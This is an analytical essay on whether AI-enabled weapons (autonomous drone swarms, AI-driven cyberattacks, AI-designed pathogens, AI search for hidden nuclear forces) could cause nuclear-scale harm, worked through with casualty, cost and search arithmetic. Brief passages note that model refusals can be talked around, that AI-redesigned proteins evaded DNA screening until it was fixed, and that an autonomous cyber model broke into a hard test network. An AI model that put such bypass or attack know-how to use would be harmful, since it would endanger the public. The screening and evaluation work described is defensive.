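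Because the definition's only measure is "destructive effect", Kallenborn asks why officials and scholars set these weapons apart. He finds that they do so because of the amount of harm, the moral objection that such weapons cannot spare civilians, and the unusual ways they kill, such as disease. The way a weapon kills matters a lot for defenses such as gas masks and vaccines, but it is a poor guide to the number of dead. A comparison with nuclear weapons should instead consider how quickly the weapon kills, because people who have time can take shelter or call for help, and how few people the attacker needs.

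The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 shows why the number of attackers matters. It killed around 100,000 people in one night with ordinary incendiary bombs, which meets this report's threshold for nuclear-scale harm. But the Americans needed 279 bombers and about 3,000 airmen over the city. Five months later, a crew of twelve dropped the Hiroshima bomb, although well over 100,000 people had worked to build it.

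### Drone swarms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous weapons would let a small group do what used to take an army. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) points out that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them. An ordinary armed drone has the same limit because it needs a pilot. Once software does the pilot's job, the size of an attack depends only on how many drones the attacker can buy and launch.

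Stuart Russell argues that AI weapons could kill on a mass scale because they have what computer scientists call scalability, meaning that an attacker can launch more of them without needing more people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compares this to Google, which answers more queries by adding computers instead of people, and concludes that "scalable death" makes a weapon of mass destruction. Synced (2017) quotes his early estimate that one truckload of small drones costing $20 to $50 each could "wipe out a medium-sized city." In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he predicts swarms that could cause tens of thousands and eventually millions of casualties, and says that a million devices could fit in one shipping container.

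Russell's container claim is about drones that did not exist when he made it. A 20-foot container holds about 33 cubic metres, so a million devices would get 33 cubic centimetres each, a cube little more than three centimetres across. That space has to hold the motors, battery, camera, chip and explosive. Russell expected special low-power chips to make such devices possible, but wrote that an autonomous quadcopter at the time had to be about 50 centimetres wide. If each of those travels in a box 50 by 50 by 20 centimetres, a container holds about 500, and the million drones that were supposed to destroy a city would need about 2,000 containers.

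Kallenborn reaches the same conclusion as Russell by a different argument. Kallenborn uses "swarm" to mean a group of drones that share information and adjust their behaviour in response, which is harder to build than a lot of drones launched together. A swarm has no obvious size limit, so a large enough one can pass any threshold of deaths. People cannot supervise thousands of drones in a battle, so a very large swarm would have to choose its own targets. Software cannot yet do that well enough to spare civilians. It would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, a soldier from a farmer who owns a rifle, and a fighting soldier from a wounded one. One drone's mistake can also spread to the rest of the swarm.

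Kallenborn therefore counts only armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. A swarm does not raise this problem if human operators approve each target.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines may eventually identify civilians better than soldiers do, partly because a robot can hold its fire without risking a human life. Kallenborn thinks this is possible in the long run but unlikely soon. If Arkin is right, Kallenborn's argument oddly implies that a swarm would stop counting as a weapon of mass destruction once its software became good enough at identifying civilians, however many people it could kill.

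Russell, by contrast, worries in the Future of Life Institute interview about attackers who want to kill civilians, perhaps every member of one ethnic group in a city. Better recognition would help them. On this view, a swarm is frightening because it could select its victims, which an atomic bomb cannot do. Russell has the stronger argument in this disagreement, and it suggests that indiscriminate effect is a poor test for classifying drones. A weapon that killed all the men of fighting age in a city and left everyone else unharmed would be highly discriminating, but nobody would consider it a conventional weapon for that reason.

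### What 100,000 deaths would take

The main reply to Russell and Kallenborn concerns cost and manufacturing. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He assumes that a small killer drone costs $100 and that half of the drones each kill one person. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to $40 million to cover delivery.

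Nuclear weapons are not obviously more expensive. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, $48.5 million for a Minuteman missile with three warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. So a state that already has nuclear weapons would save little or nothing by switching to drones. But these prices leave out most of the cost of becoming a nuclear power. A state without enriched uranium or plutonium cannot buy a B61, and Maas and colleagues grant that drones might appeal to such a state because their parts are easier to get.

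Their argument about production has held up less well. They cite a 2019 forecast that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The forecast was about larger aircraft, and the war in Ukraine has since created an industry for small ones. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and Ukrainian factories have continued to make millions of them in 2026. Most of these still have human pilots, at least until the last stretch of the flight. At 4.5 million a year, making Aguirre's 200,000 drones would take about 16 days.

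Aguirre's success rate is the weaker part of the estimate. The number of drones an attack needs is

N = D / (a × f × k),

where D is the number of deaths, a is the share of drones that get through the defences, f is the share of those that find and hit a person, and k is the chance that a hit kills. Each drone hits a different person at most once. If half get through, half of those find someone and 40 percent of hits kill, then one drone in ten causes a death, and 100,000 deaths take a million drones.

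Even this success rate may be too high, judging by the war in Ukraine. Nobody has a reliable count of drone deaths there, but if 4.5 million drones killed 100,000 soldiers in a year, that would be one death for every 45 drones. The table applies the three success rates to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The top row uses Aguirre's price of $100 per drone, and the others use $500, which is more typical in Ukraine. Like Aguirre's estimate, the table doubles the costs to cover delivery.

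| Drones per death | Drones needed | Cost | Containers, at 500 each | Output at 4.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Aguirre) | 200,000 | $40 million | 400 | 16 days |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | 2,000 | 81 days |
| 45 (assumed for Ukraine) | 4,500,000 | $4.5 billion | 9,000 | 1 year |

The bottom row probably understates how deadly drones would be in an attack on an unprepared city. Soldiers in Ukraine dig in, spread out and hang nets over their roads, while a crowd in a street has no such protection. But a drone has to find its victims one at a time, so people would have time to take cover, which a nuclear blast doesn't allow because it is over in seconds. After the first few minutes most people would be indoors, and each further death would take more drones.

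Delivery is also harder than a doubled price suggests. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. The operation took a year and a half to prepare, and President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. Autonomous drones would not need pilots, but the attacker would still need lorries, drivers and warehouses, and would still risk discovery. Even Aguirre's attack is about 1,700 times as large as Ukraine's.

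This makes a terrorist attack on a nuclear scale unlikely for now. Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could prepare one unnoticed, and Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, notes that swarms need a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to attacks on the information they share. Russell agrees that small numbers of home-made weapons are unlikely to kill on that scale, though they might raise the deaths in an atrocity from tens to hundreds. Russell stresses the danger that manufacturers will sell autonomous drones in bulk and that some will reach armed groups, as Kalashnikovs have. Russell wants makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are and to build in switches that can disable the drones.

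Within a few years, if not already, a state with large drone factories will probably be able to kill tens of thousands of people in an attack on a poorly defended city. Maas and colleagues do not deny this, and they accept Kallenborn's view that swarms could match the bombs of 1945. Their chapter is about global catastrophes, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, so their reply does not refute premise 3, which requires only tens of thousands of deaths.

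It is less clear why a state would want such a weapon. Most states with the factories to build one also have missiles and bombers, and some have nuclear weapons. Kallenborn thinks swarms would deter badly because defences against them vary so much. An attacker would not know how large C, the cost of retaliation in the deterrence formula, would be. A government that already has better ways of destroying a city gains little from an uncertain one, though a state with a drone industry and no nuclear programme might still want it.

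No army is known to have used a swarm of even a thousand armed drones that choose their own targets. Russell told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that a determined national project could produce mass swarm weapons in under two years. More than five years later, activists say that armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few places but have not deployed them widely, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Russell's forecast depended on someone paying for the project, so this does not refute it. There is still no treaty. Around 100 countries supported rules for weapons with little or no human oversight at the UN talks in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel resisted, and the meeting ended with a pledge to keep talking for up to two more years.

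### Cyberattack

Judged only by how few people an attacker needs, cyberattack would be the most dangerous of the three candidates. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest test network, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find flaws through original research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

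The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than planned. A live security team might have noticed them. But each attempt cost $168, so an attacker could fail a hundred times against a company for less than $17,000. Progress has also been very fast. Before April 2026, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

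AI has also begun to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and announced this on 5 December 2026 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

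Cryptography hides messages and proves where they come from. When a computer installs an update, it checks a digital signature to confirm that it came from the software's maker. Someone who could forge signatures might put malicious software on millions of machines that would accept it as genuine. There is no public information on whether the new weaknesses could lead to such an attack.

To kill people, an attacker who has entered a company's office network must still reach the machines that control physical equipment, make that equipment do something dangerous, defeat any protections that do not run on software, and keep the damage going until people die. The institute's test measured the beginning of this sequence.

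Past blackouts suggest that the later steps are hard. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored it within about six hours. A very successful attack might resemble the blackout of February 2021, when a winter storm left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas without electricity, many for days in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. If deaths rise in proportion, an attacker would need about 400 blackouts of that size to kill 100,000 people. One independent estimate put the Texan deaths at about 700, which would still require more than 140 blackouts.

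Deaths may not rise in proportion to the length of an outage. A region without power for two months would run short of clean water, medicine and fuel, and could lose far more people per day than Texas did. To cause such a long outage, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, in many places, rather than just switch it off. Failures at single sites can also kill many people. Gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, and floods from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China killed about 26,000 in 1975. But the dam failed because of a typhoon's heavy rain, and taking control of a dam's gates would not necessarily let a hacker break its walls. A cyberattack alone could conceivably cause nuclear-scale harm, but there is little evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack.

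80,000 Hours thinks that even the worst cyberattack would fall far short of an extinction-level event, and that the gravest danger is hackers getting hold of things such as nuclear arsenals, autonomous weapons or the knowledge needed to make a pathogen. Maas and colleagues mention that terrorists could hack an existing fleet of armed drones and take it over. They would then not need to manufacture, store or transport the drones themselves. A country with a million autonomous drones in storage would have to protect them about as carefully as its missiles.

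### Agents that AI helps to design

A lethal chemical or biological weapon counts as a weapon of mass destruction under the UN's 1948 definition, even if an AI designed it. It is still unclear whether AI makes such weapons deadlier or easier to obtain.

The best-known evidence is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues. In under six hours, a company's drug-discovery software produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. 80,000 Hours describes the work as a computational proof that such tools could be misused. The search was only as reliable as the software's toxicity predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted or whether a chemist could make them.

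Known nerve agents can kill in very small doses, yet no chemical attack has come close to the death toll at Nagasaki. The difficulty lies in producing a large quantity, storing it safely and spreading it over people who may run away or stand upwind, rather than in making the agent toxic enough. A deadlier molecule would make it somewhat easier to produce enough, but would help much less with storage and delivery. AI-designed chemical agents are therefore unlikely to cause nuclear-scale harm in a single attack, unless a state makes and delivers them on an industrial scale.

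Biological agents differ because a contagious disease spreads on its own. Suppose each infected person infects two others and one in a hundred dies. Killing 100,000 people takes ten million infections, which a single case would reach in 23 rounds of transmission. At five days a round, that is almost four months. The attacker doesn't need a fleet of lorries or a large stock of the agent. A pathogen can therefore kill more people than the drone swarm and takes fewer people to use, and it is completely indiscriminate. It is much slower than a bomb, which gives governments time to respond, though perhaps not enough.

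Several results from 2025 suggest that AI has become useful for this sort of biology. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. The best model that Götting and colleagues tested got 43.8 percent of the questions right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. According to 80,000 Hours, the research group Epoch AI thought this result made it especially credible that current models could give amateur bioterrorists significant help, because the questions depend on practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. That is stronger evidence than a list of predictions, although these viruses are harmless to people and among the simplest viruses.

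*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial, published in 2026, that points the other way. Researchers divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them harmless tasks like those involved in work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

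The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing it. The trial is better evidence about novices than any written test, but it used models from the middle of 2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from good advice. Repeating the trial with current models and experienced scientists would be more useful than another written test.

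The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of how hard it can be for a group that wants a weapon to make one. It had something like a billion dollars. Kallenborn told the Future of Life Institute that a member once fell into a vat of what the cult believed was an extremely deadly toxin and climbed out unharmed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far fewer than the cult intended. People cite this history to show that money is not enough to get a working weapon. It can also support the worry that AI could make such weapons easier to build, since Aum had money, premises and willing members and mainly lacked expertise, which AI may be able to supply.

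States already have the expertise to make biological weapons, but armies largely gave them up because a disease can infect the side that released it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Kallenborn warns that this restraint could weaken if autonomous drones let an army control where a chemical or biological agent goes. A contagious disease would still spread beyond its first victims, so the warning applies best to chemical agents and to diseases that do not pass from person to person.

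Safeguards exist at several points between an idea and a weapon. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and can reserve the most capable biological tools for approved scientists. Firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for known dangers. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past this screening. They helped the firms correct their software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. They ran these tests only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

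The screening result is encouraging because the researchers found the gap before any known attacker did, but not every supplier screens its orders. 80,000 Hours points out that people may also get around a model's refusals by talking it out of its restrictions, stealing it, or using a model that anyone can download. Safeguards at the physical stages should last longer, since an attacker can copy a model at almost no cost but still needs a laboratory, materials and time.

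### Whether AI is the weapon or the means of finding one

AI plays a different part in each of these weapons. In a drone swarm, it is a component. Without the software, an attack with 200,000 drones would need 200,000 pilots, as many people as an army. In a cyberattack, the AI agent carries out the intrusion, but any deaths would come from a power cut, a gas leak or a flood. With a designed pathogen, AI is used only before the weapon exists, so deleting the model afterward would not limit the spread of the disease.

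The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction sorts weapons by their effects, so what a state would have to argue depends on the kind of AI weapon. To include autonomous swarms, it would have to show that they are a new type of weapon with effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb, and persuade the Conference on Disarmament to say so. An AI-designed germ is already covered, because the definition has included lethal biological weapons since 1948. No cyberattack has yet had effects that would qualify it. A bomb dropped on a building from a Maven target list is an ordinary bomb, although it counts as an AI weapon in the broad sense. A legal class of all AI weapons would therefore include many that kill few people and some that are already banned.

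Classing AI as a weapon of mass destruction would also point inspectors at the wrong things. They would need to watch drone factories and explosives to limit swarms, and laboratories and the firms that sell DNA to limit pathogens. The AI model is the only element all three candidates share, but it is a general tool, and the same model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it. In 1945 and 1946 American physicists ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Nobody has since classed computers as weapons of mass destruction, although Western governments did restrict exports of powerful ones to the Soviet bloc. Governments can likewise control AI models without classing them as weapons.

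Defenders of the comparison can reasonably answer that if AI search can keep finding dangerous weapons, the search is a greater danger than anything it has found so far, and rules written only after each weapon appears will always be late. Nuclear weapons went from theory to use in twelve years, as 80,000 Hours notes, and AI could shorten that interval for the next weapon. The General Assembly's procedure of review, recommendation and then negotiation could easily take longer than that.

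The answer is persuasive as a reason to control the most capable models, but it relies on weapons that nobody has yet identified. Among the weapons people can already describe, pathogens support premise 3 best, followed by swarms built by an industrial state. The premise is therefore probably true on the direct route, though no AI weapon has yet killed on a nuclear scale. The reasons have more to do with biology and mass production than with any property AI weapons share.

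## Could AI find hidden nuclear forces?

AI search could also lead to mass death without producing a new weapon. Suppose a government used it to locate all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The government might then believe it could destroy them before the rival could retaliate, and be tempted to try. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons. A counterforce attack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate is called a disarming first strike.

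A strike on hidden nuclear forces would have to be almost perfect. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker missed one such submarine and shot down 90 percent of its warheads, 20 would still get through.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is weakening the protection of nuclear arsenals. States protect their missiles by hardening or hiding them, but more accurate weapons can destroy hardened missiles, and better sensors can find hidden ones. Silos are in known places, so their missiles survive behind concrete and steel or by launching before the enemy's warheads arrive. Mobile launchers, the large missile trucks used by Russia and China, survive by moving and hiding. Submarines hide underwater for months at a time.

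### Searching for submarines

The standard formula for a search of the open sea goes back to the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. Suppose a ship or drone detects any submarine within 10 kilometres on either side, so that it sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide. At 20 kilometres an hour, it covers 40,000 square kilometres in 100 hours. That is 4 percent of a patrol area of a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt. If the search is random, the chance of finding a given submarine is

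P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A),

where W is the sweep width, v the searcher's speed, t the time and A the patrol area. For one searcher, Wvt/A is 0.04 and P is about 4 percent. Fifty searchers together sweep an area twice the size of the patrol area, but P reaches only about 86 percent, because random tracks overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

A disarming strike requires finding every submarine. If there are ten, and each has an independent 86.5 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding them all is about 23 percent.

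| Searchers | Sweep width | Chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 km | 4% | almost zero |
| 50 | 10 km | 63% | 1% |
| 50 | 20 km | 86% | 23% |
| 50 | 40 km | 98% | 83% |
| 114 | 20 km | 99% | 90% |

The result depends heavily on the sweep width. If AI doubled the range at which sonar could detect a submarine, the chance of finding all ten would rise from 23 to 83 percent. If engineers then made the submarines quieter and cut the range to half its original value, the chance would fall to 1 percent. Spreading the submarines over twice the area has the same effect as halving the sweep width. It is also easier to find every submarine in a smaller fleet. Britain's only nuclear forces are its missile submarines, and it normally keeps one at sea, so in this example an enemy would have an 86 percent chance of finding it.

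A real search would in most ways be harder than the formula implies. A submarine that hears a searcher coming can move away. Whales, wrecks and other vessels cause false alarms, and investigating them takes time away from the search. The attacker must also keep track of each submarine it finds until it has found the rest, since destroying one would alert the others. If it has a 90 percent chance of keeping track of each submarine, it has only a 35 percent chance of keeping track of all ten. Its overall chance of success then drops from 23 percent to about 8 percent.

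The formula may also overstate how hard the search is. If all ten submarines have the same noisy pump, a method that finds one will probably find the others, and the chance of finding all ten could approach 86 percent. AI might also learn where submarines tend to patrol, which would shrink the area to search. But as in the game with the hidden missile, a navy that suspected this could send its submarines somewhere less predictable.

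The real ocean is also much larger than the example. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of targets in Russia. That is 300 times the area in the example, so even a 23 percent chance of finding all ten submarines would take about 15,000 searchers. With sensors that detected submarines five kilometres away, scanning the whole area once a day would take 10,000 flying drones or 100,000 underwater ones. They compare these figures to the number of commercial aircraft in flight and ships at sea at any moment.

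Searching is easier where submarines must pass through a narrow strait. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and partly because they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home than American ones do. That gives an enemy less water to search, but it also lets the submarines' own navies protect them.

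### What the sea lets through

AI can pick a faint signal out of noise, but the signal first has to reach a sensor. Radar barely penetrates seawater. A submarine moving fast near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if it were already pointed at the right spot. Fetter and Sankaran write that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

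Magnetic sensors can detect submarines only at short range. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive works only ten times as far away. Conventional sensors can detect a well-shielded submarine at a few hundred metres. Very sensitive quantum sensors might extend that to a few kilometres, if their operators could filter out natural changes in the field that are far larger than the signal.

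Sound travels further underwater than other signals, but modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy said they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

The most recent detailed assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that the only combination that would improve submarine detection is using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Sanchez calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

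Other researchers are less confident. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concluded that hiding these submarines may become impossibly difficult by the 2050s. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a Chinese network with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. The network could seriously hamper submarines that need to operate near China, but it is less of a threat to missile submarines, which can fire from far away.

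Sanchez's conclusion is probably right about the known methods. But if AI made sensor research ten times faster, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, the progress Sanchez expects over several decades could arrive in a few years. AI might also invent a method nobody has thought of, and a review of existing technology cannot rule that out.

### Launchers and silos

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because light and radar waves pass through air much better than through water. Winter-Levy describes finding launchers as a typical pattern-recognition problem. Intelligence agencies have many pictures of them, some from parades in Beijing, and more satellite data than human analysts can review.

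Camera satellites need daylight and clear skies, which occur together only about 30 percent of the time over land. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and small ones now cost $5 million to $10 million each. In a 2007 study for the US Congress, each additional radar satellite would have cost about $1 billion. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as one of those in the study, so matching its coverage would take about 100 small satellites, costing $500 million to $1 billion in total.

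Once a satellite has spotted a launcher, the number of warheads needed to destroy it depends heavily on how soon they arrive. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen after half an hour, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and China. If one nuclear warhead destroys launchers within five kilometres, covering that area takes at least 16 warheads. If the delay were only ten minutes, it would take at least two.

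AI can shorten the time it takes to analyse an image, as it did in the war with Iran, but it cannot make the missile fly faster. The attacker could correct the missile's course in flight, but only if the missile accepts outside signals. Press explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on such signals, because an enemy might manipulate the signals or use the connection to attack the weapon's software. The attacker could also fire from closer. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

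False alarms are a bigger problem on land than at sea because launchers share the roads with many other vehicles. According to Fetter and Sankaran, software that mistook only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker that struck every target would use 101 warheads for each launcher, and the American stockpile of 3,700 would be enough for only 36 launchers. Checking each target a second time would help a great deal if the two checks made different mistakes, but a good decoy might fool both.

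Defenders also have cheap ways to make the search harder. In the same interview as Winter-Levy, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, mentioned covering roads with netting, building decoys and moving launchers at night. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary lorry. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) found that simple changes in how crews operate launchers are enough to keep the launchers safe from satellite tracking today. Earlier studies had made tracking look too easy by assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly.

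Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was more cautious about China, doubting that a proposed American radar system could follow its launchers continuously. But Li warned that the United States had so many warheads that the launchers might still not survive. China's arsenal has grown considerably since then.

Silos have become much more vulnerable, though mostly for reasons unrelated to AI search. Press calculates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985. Better guidance has raised that to about 96 percent. An attack on 100 silos would leave about four intact instead of 21. The chance of destroying all 100 would still be less than 2 percent, assuming the outcome at each silo is independent of the others.

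Press adds that attackers can now aim a third warhead at each silo. In the past, the first explosions were too likely to destroy warheads arriving after them. By the same arithmetic, a third warhead would raise the chance of destroying all 100 silos to about 45 percent. That assumes the missiles are still in the silos, but a defender that detects the attack could have almost half an hour to launch them.

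Lieber and Press's argument is therefore strongest for silos, which nobody needs AI to find, and weakest for submarines.

### If one state has a large lead in AI

Most of these assessments assume that the defender has time to respond, but a state with a large enough lead in AI might move too fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI far beyond human ability could let one state dominate the others, partly by undermining nuclear deterrence, and that rivals might sabotage its AI projects to prevent this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that such AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

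In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think Aschenbrenner could be right but are not convinced. Nuclear weapons are simple enough that the first ones contained no computers, and today's are not connected to a network an attacker could enter. No AI, however intelligent, can detect the sound of a submarine's engine once it has faded into the noise of the sea. Goldstein and Salib also warn against assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI can do anything.

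Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender can overwhelm the attacker's missile defence by building more missiles. If AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000, building more missiles becomes a losing strategy. The same savings would pay for thousands of satellites and underwater drones.

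A tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, such as welding and assembly. Pimpale points out that much of the price of components also covers engineering and testing, so AI could reduce some of those costs too. But the attacker would still have to find launchers hidden under cheap netting and among decoys, and rivals would probably notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors long before they were ready.

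The attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the enemy's forces. Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly help through cyberattacks on nuclear command networks, though how well they would work is very uncertain. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door that an intruder could have used to send launch orders to American submarines. AI has since become very good at finding flaws in software, as its results on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network show.

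Still, an attacker cannot safely rehearse on the real network, because the enemy might take the intrusion for the start of a war. Cutting off a submarine's communications also does not disarm it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

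The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. This seems the most reasonable view of what AI could do within the next decade or so, though a leader might misjudge the odds of success. The essay also considers gradual pressure and persuasion as ways of avoiding retaliation.

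### Why a mistaken belief could be enough

Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. It worked well under ideal conditions, but when the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, it was right only 25 percent of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. Suppose a similar program were used to locate ten submarines. The chance that all ten locations were correct would be about 35 percent if the program were right 90 percent of the time, but about one in a million if it were right 25 percent of the time. A leader who trusted the program's estimate would badly overestimate the chance of success.

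In peacetime, almost nobody would be tempted to attack by even a 35 percent chance of success. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, even during the years when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines.

A first strike that would seem insane in ordinary times could become a serious option in a crisis, if a leader believes the enemy is about to attack anyway. Holding back would then no longer avoid the war, and destroying most of the enemy's weapons may seem better than waiting for all of them to arrive. In the deterrence formula, the attacker's gain, G, now includes the cities the leader hopes to save.

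A state that fears a disarming strike may be just as dangerous as its rival, since it cannot check how good the rival's search software is. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that doubts about second-strike forces could lead a state to spread its weapons across more kinds of launcher or adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Launching early keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos but makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

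Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, similarly expect that states worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. Goldstein and Salib list possible forms, including "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone stops them. A state could also give more officers authority to launch, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile of its own. Each measure would make a disarming strike less attractive and an accidental war more likely. Pimpale thinks governments could start making such changes before anyone has built a system that can find their weapons. AI could therefore lead indirectly to nuclear catastrophe without being able to find hidden weapons.

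A conventional war could cause the same fear by accident. Some of China's regional missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If an American targeting system ranked their launchers highly because they threatened ships and airbases, China could mistake attacks on them for the start of a disarming strike. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that AI-aided attacks on nuclear sites could provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India attacked such sites in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

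### How AI could help the side that hides

Defenders can also use AI to make their forces harder to find or destroy. Fetter and Sankaran suggest using generative AI to produce fake radio traffic, with hundreds of cheap transmitters imitating each real one. Software can also help quiet a submarine or plan less predictable patrols. Large constellations of small satellites could provide warning and communications that would be very hard to destroy, since losing any one satellite would matter little. A government that trusts its warning system and expects its weapons to survive has less reason to launch in a hurry.

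Defenders also have an advantage in testing. The program that beat KataGo practised against an exact copy of its opponent. A navy can similarly use AI to search for its own submarines, whose positions it knows, and then fix whatever gives them away. Its enemy may never find out whether a suspected contact was a submarine, and cannot rehearse a strike on the whole fleet.

Using the same methods to deceive an enemy's AI is harder because the defender cannot see the software, though it may not need to. Fetter and Sankaran cite experiments in which images altered to fool one image-recognition system also fooled others built independently. There is still no complete defence against such images, but no known attack works against every system.

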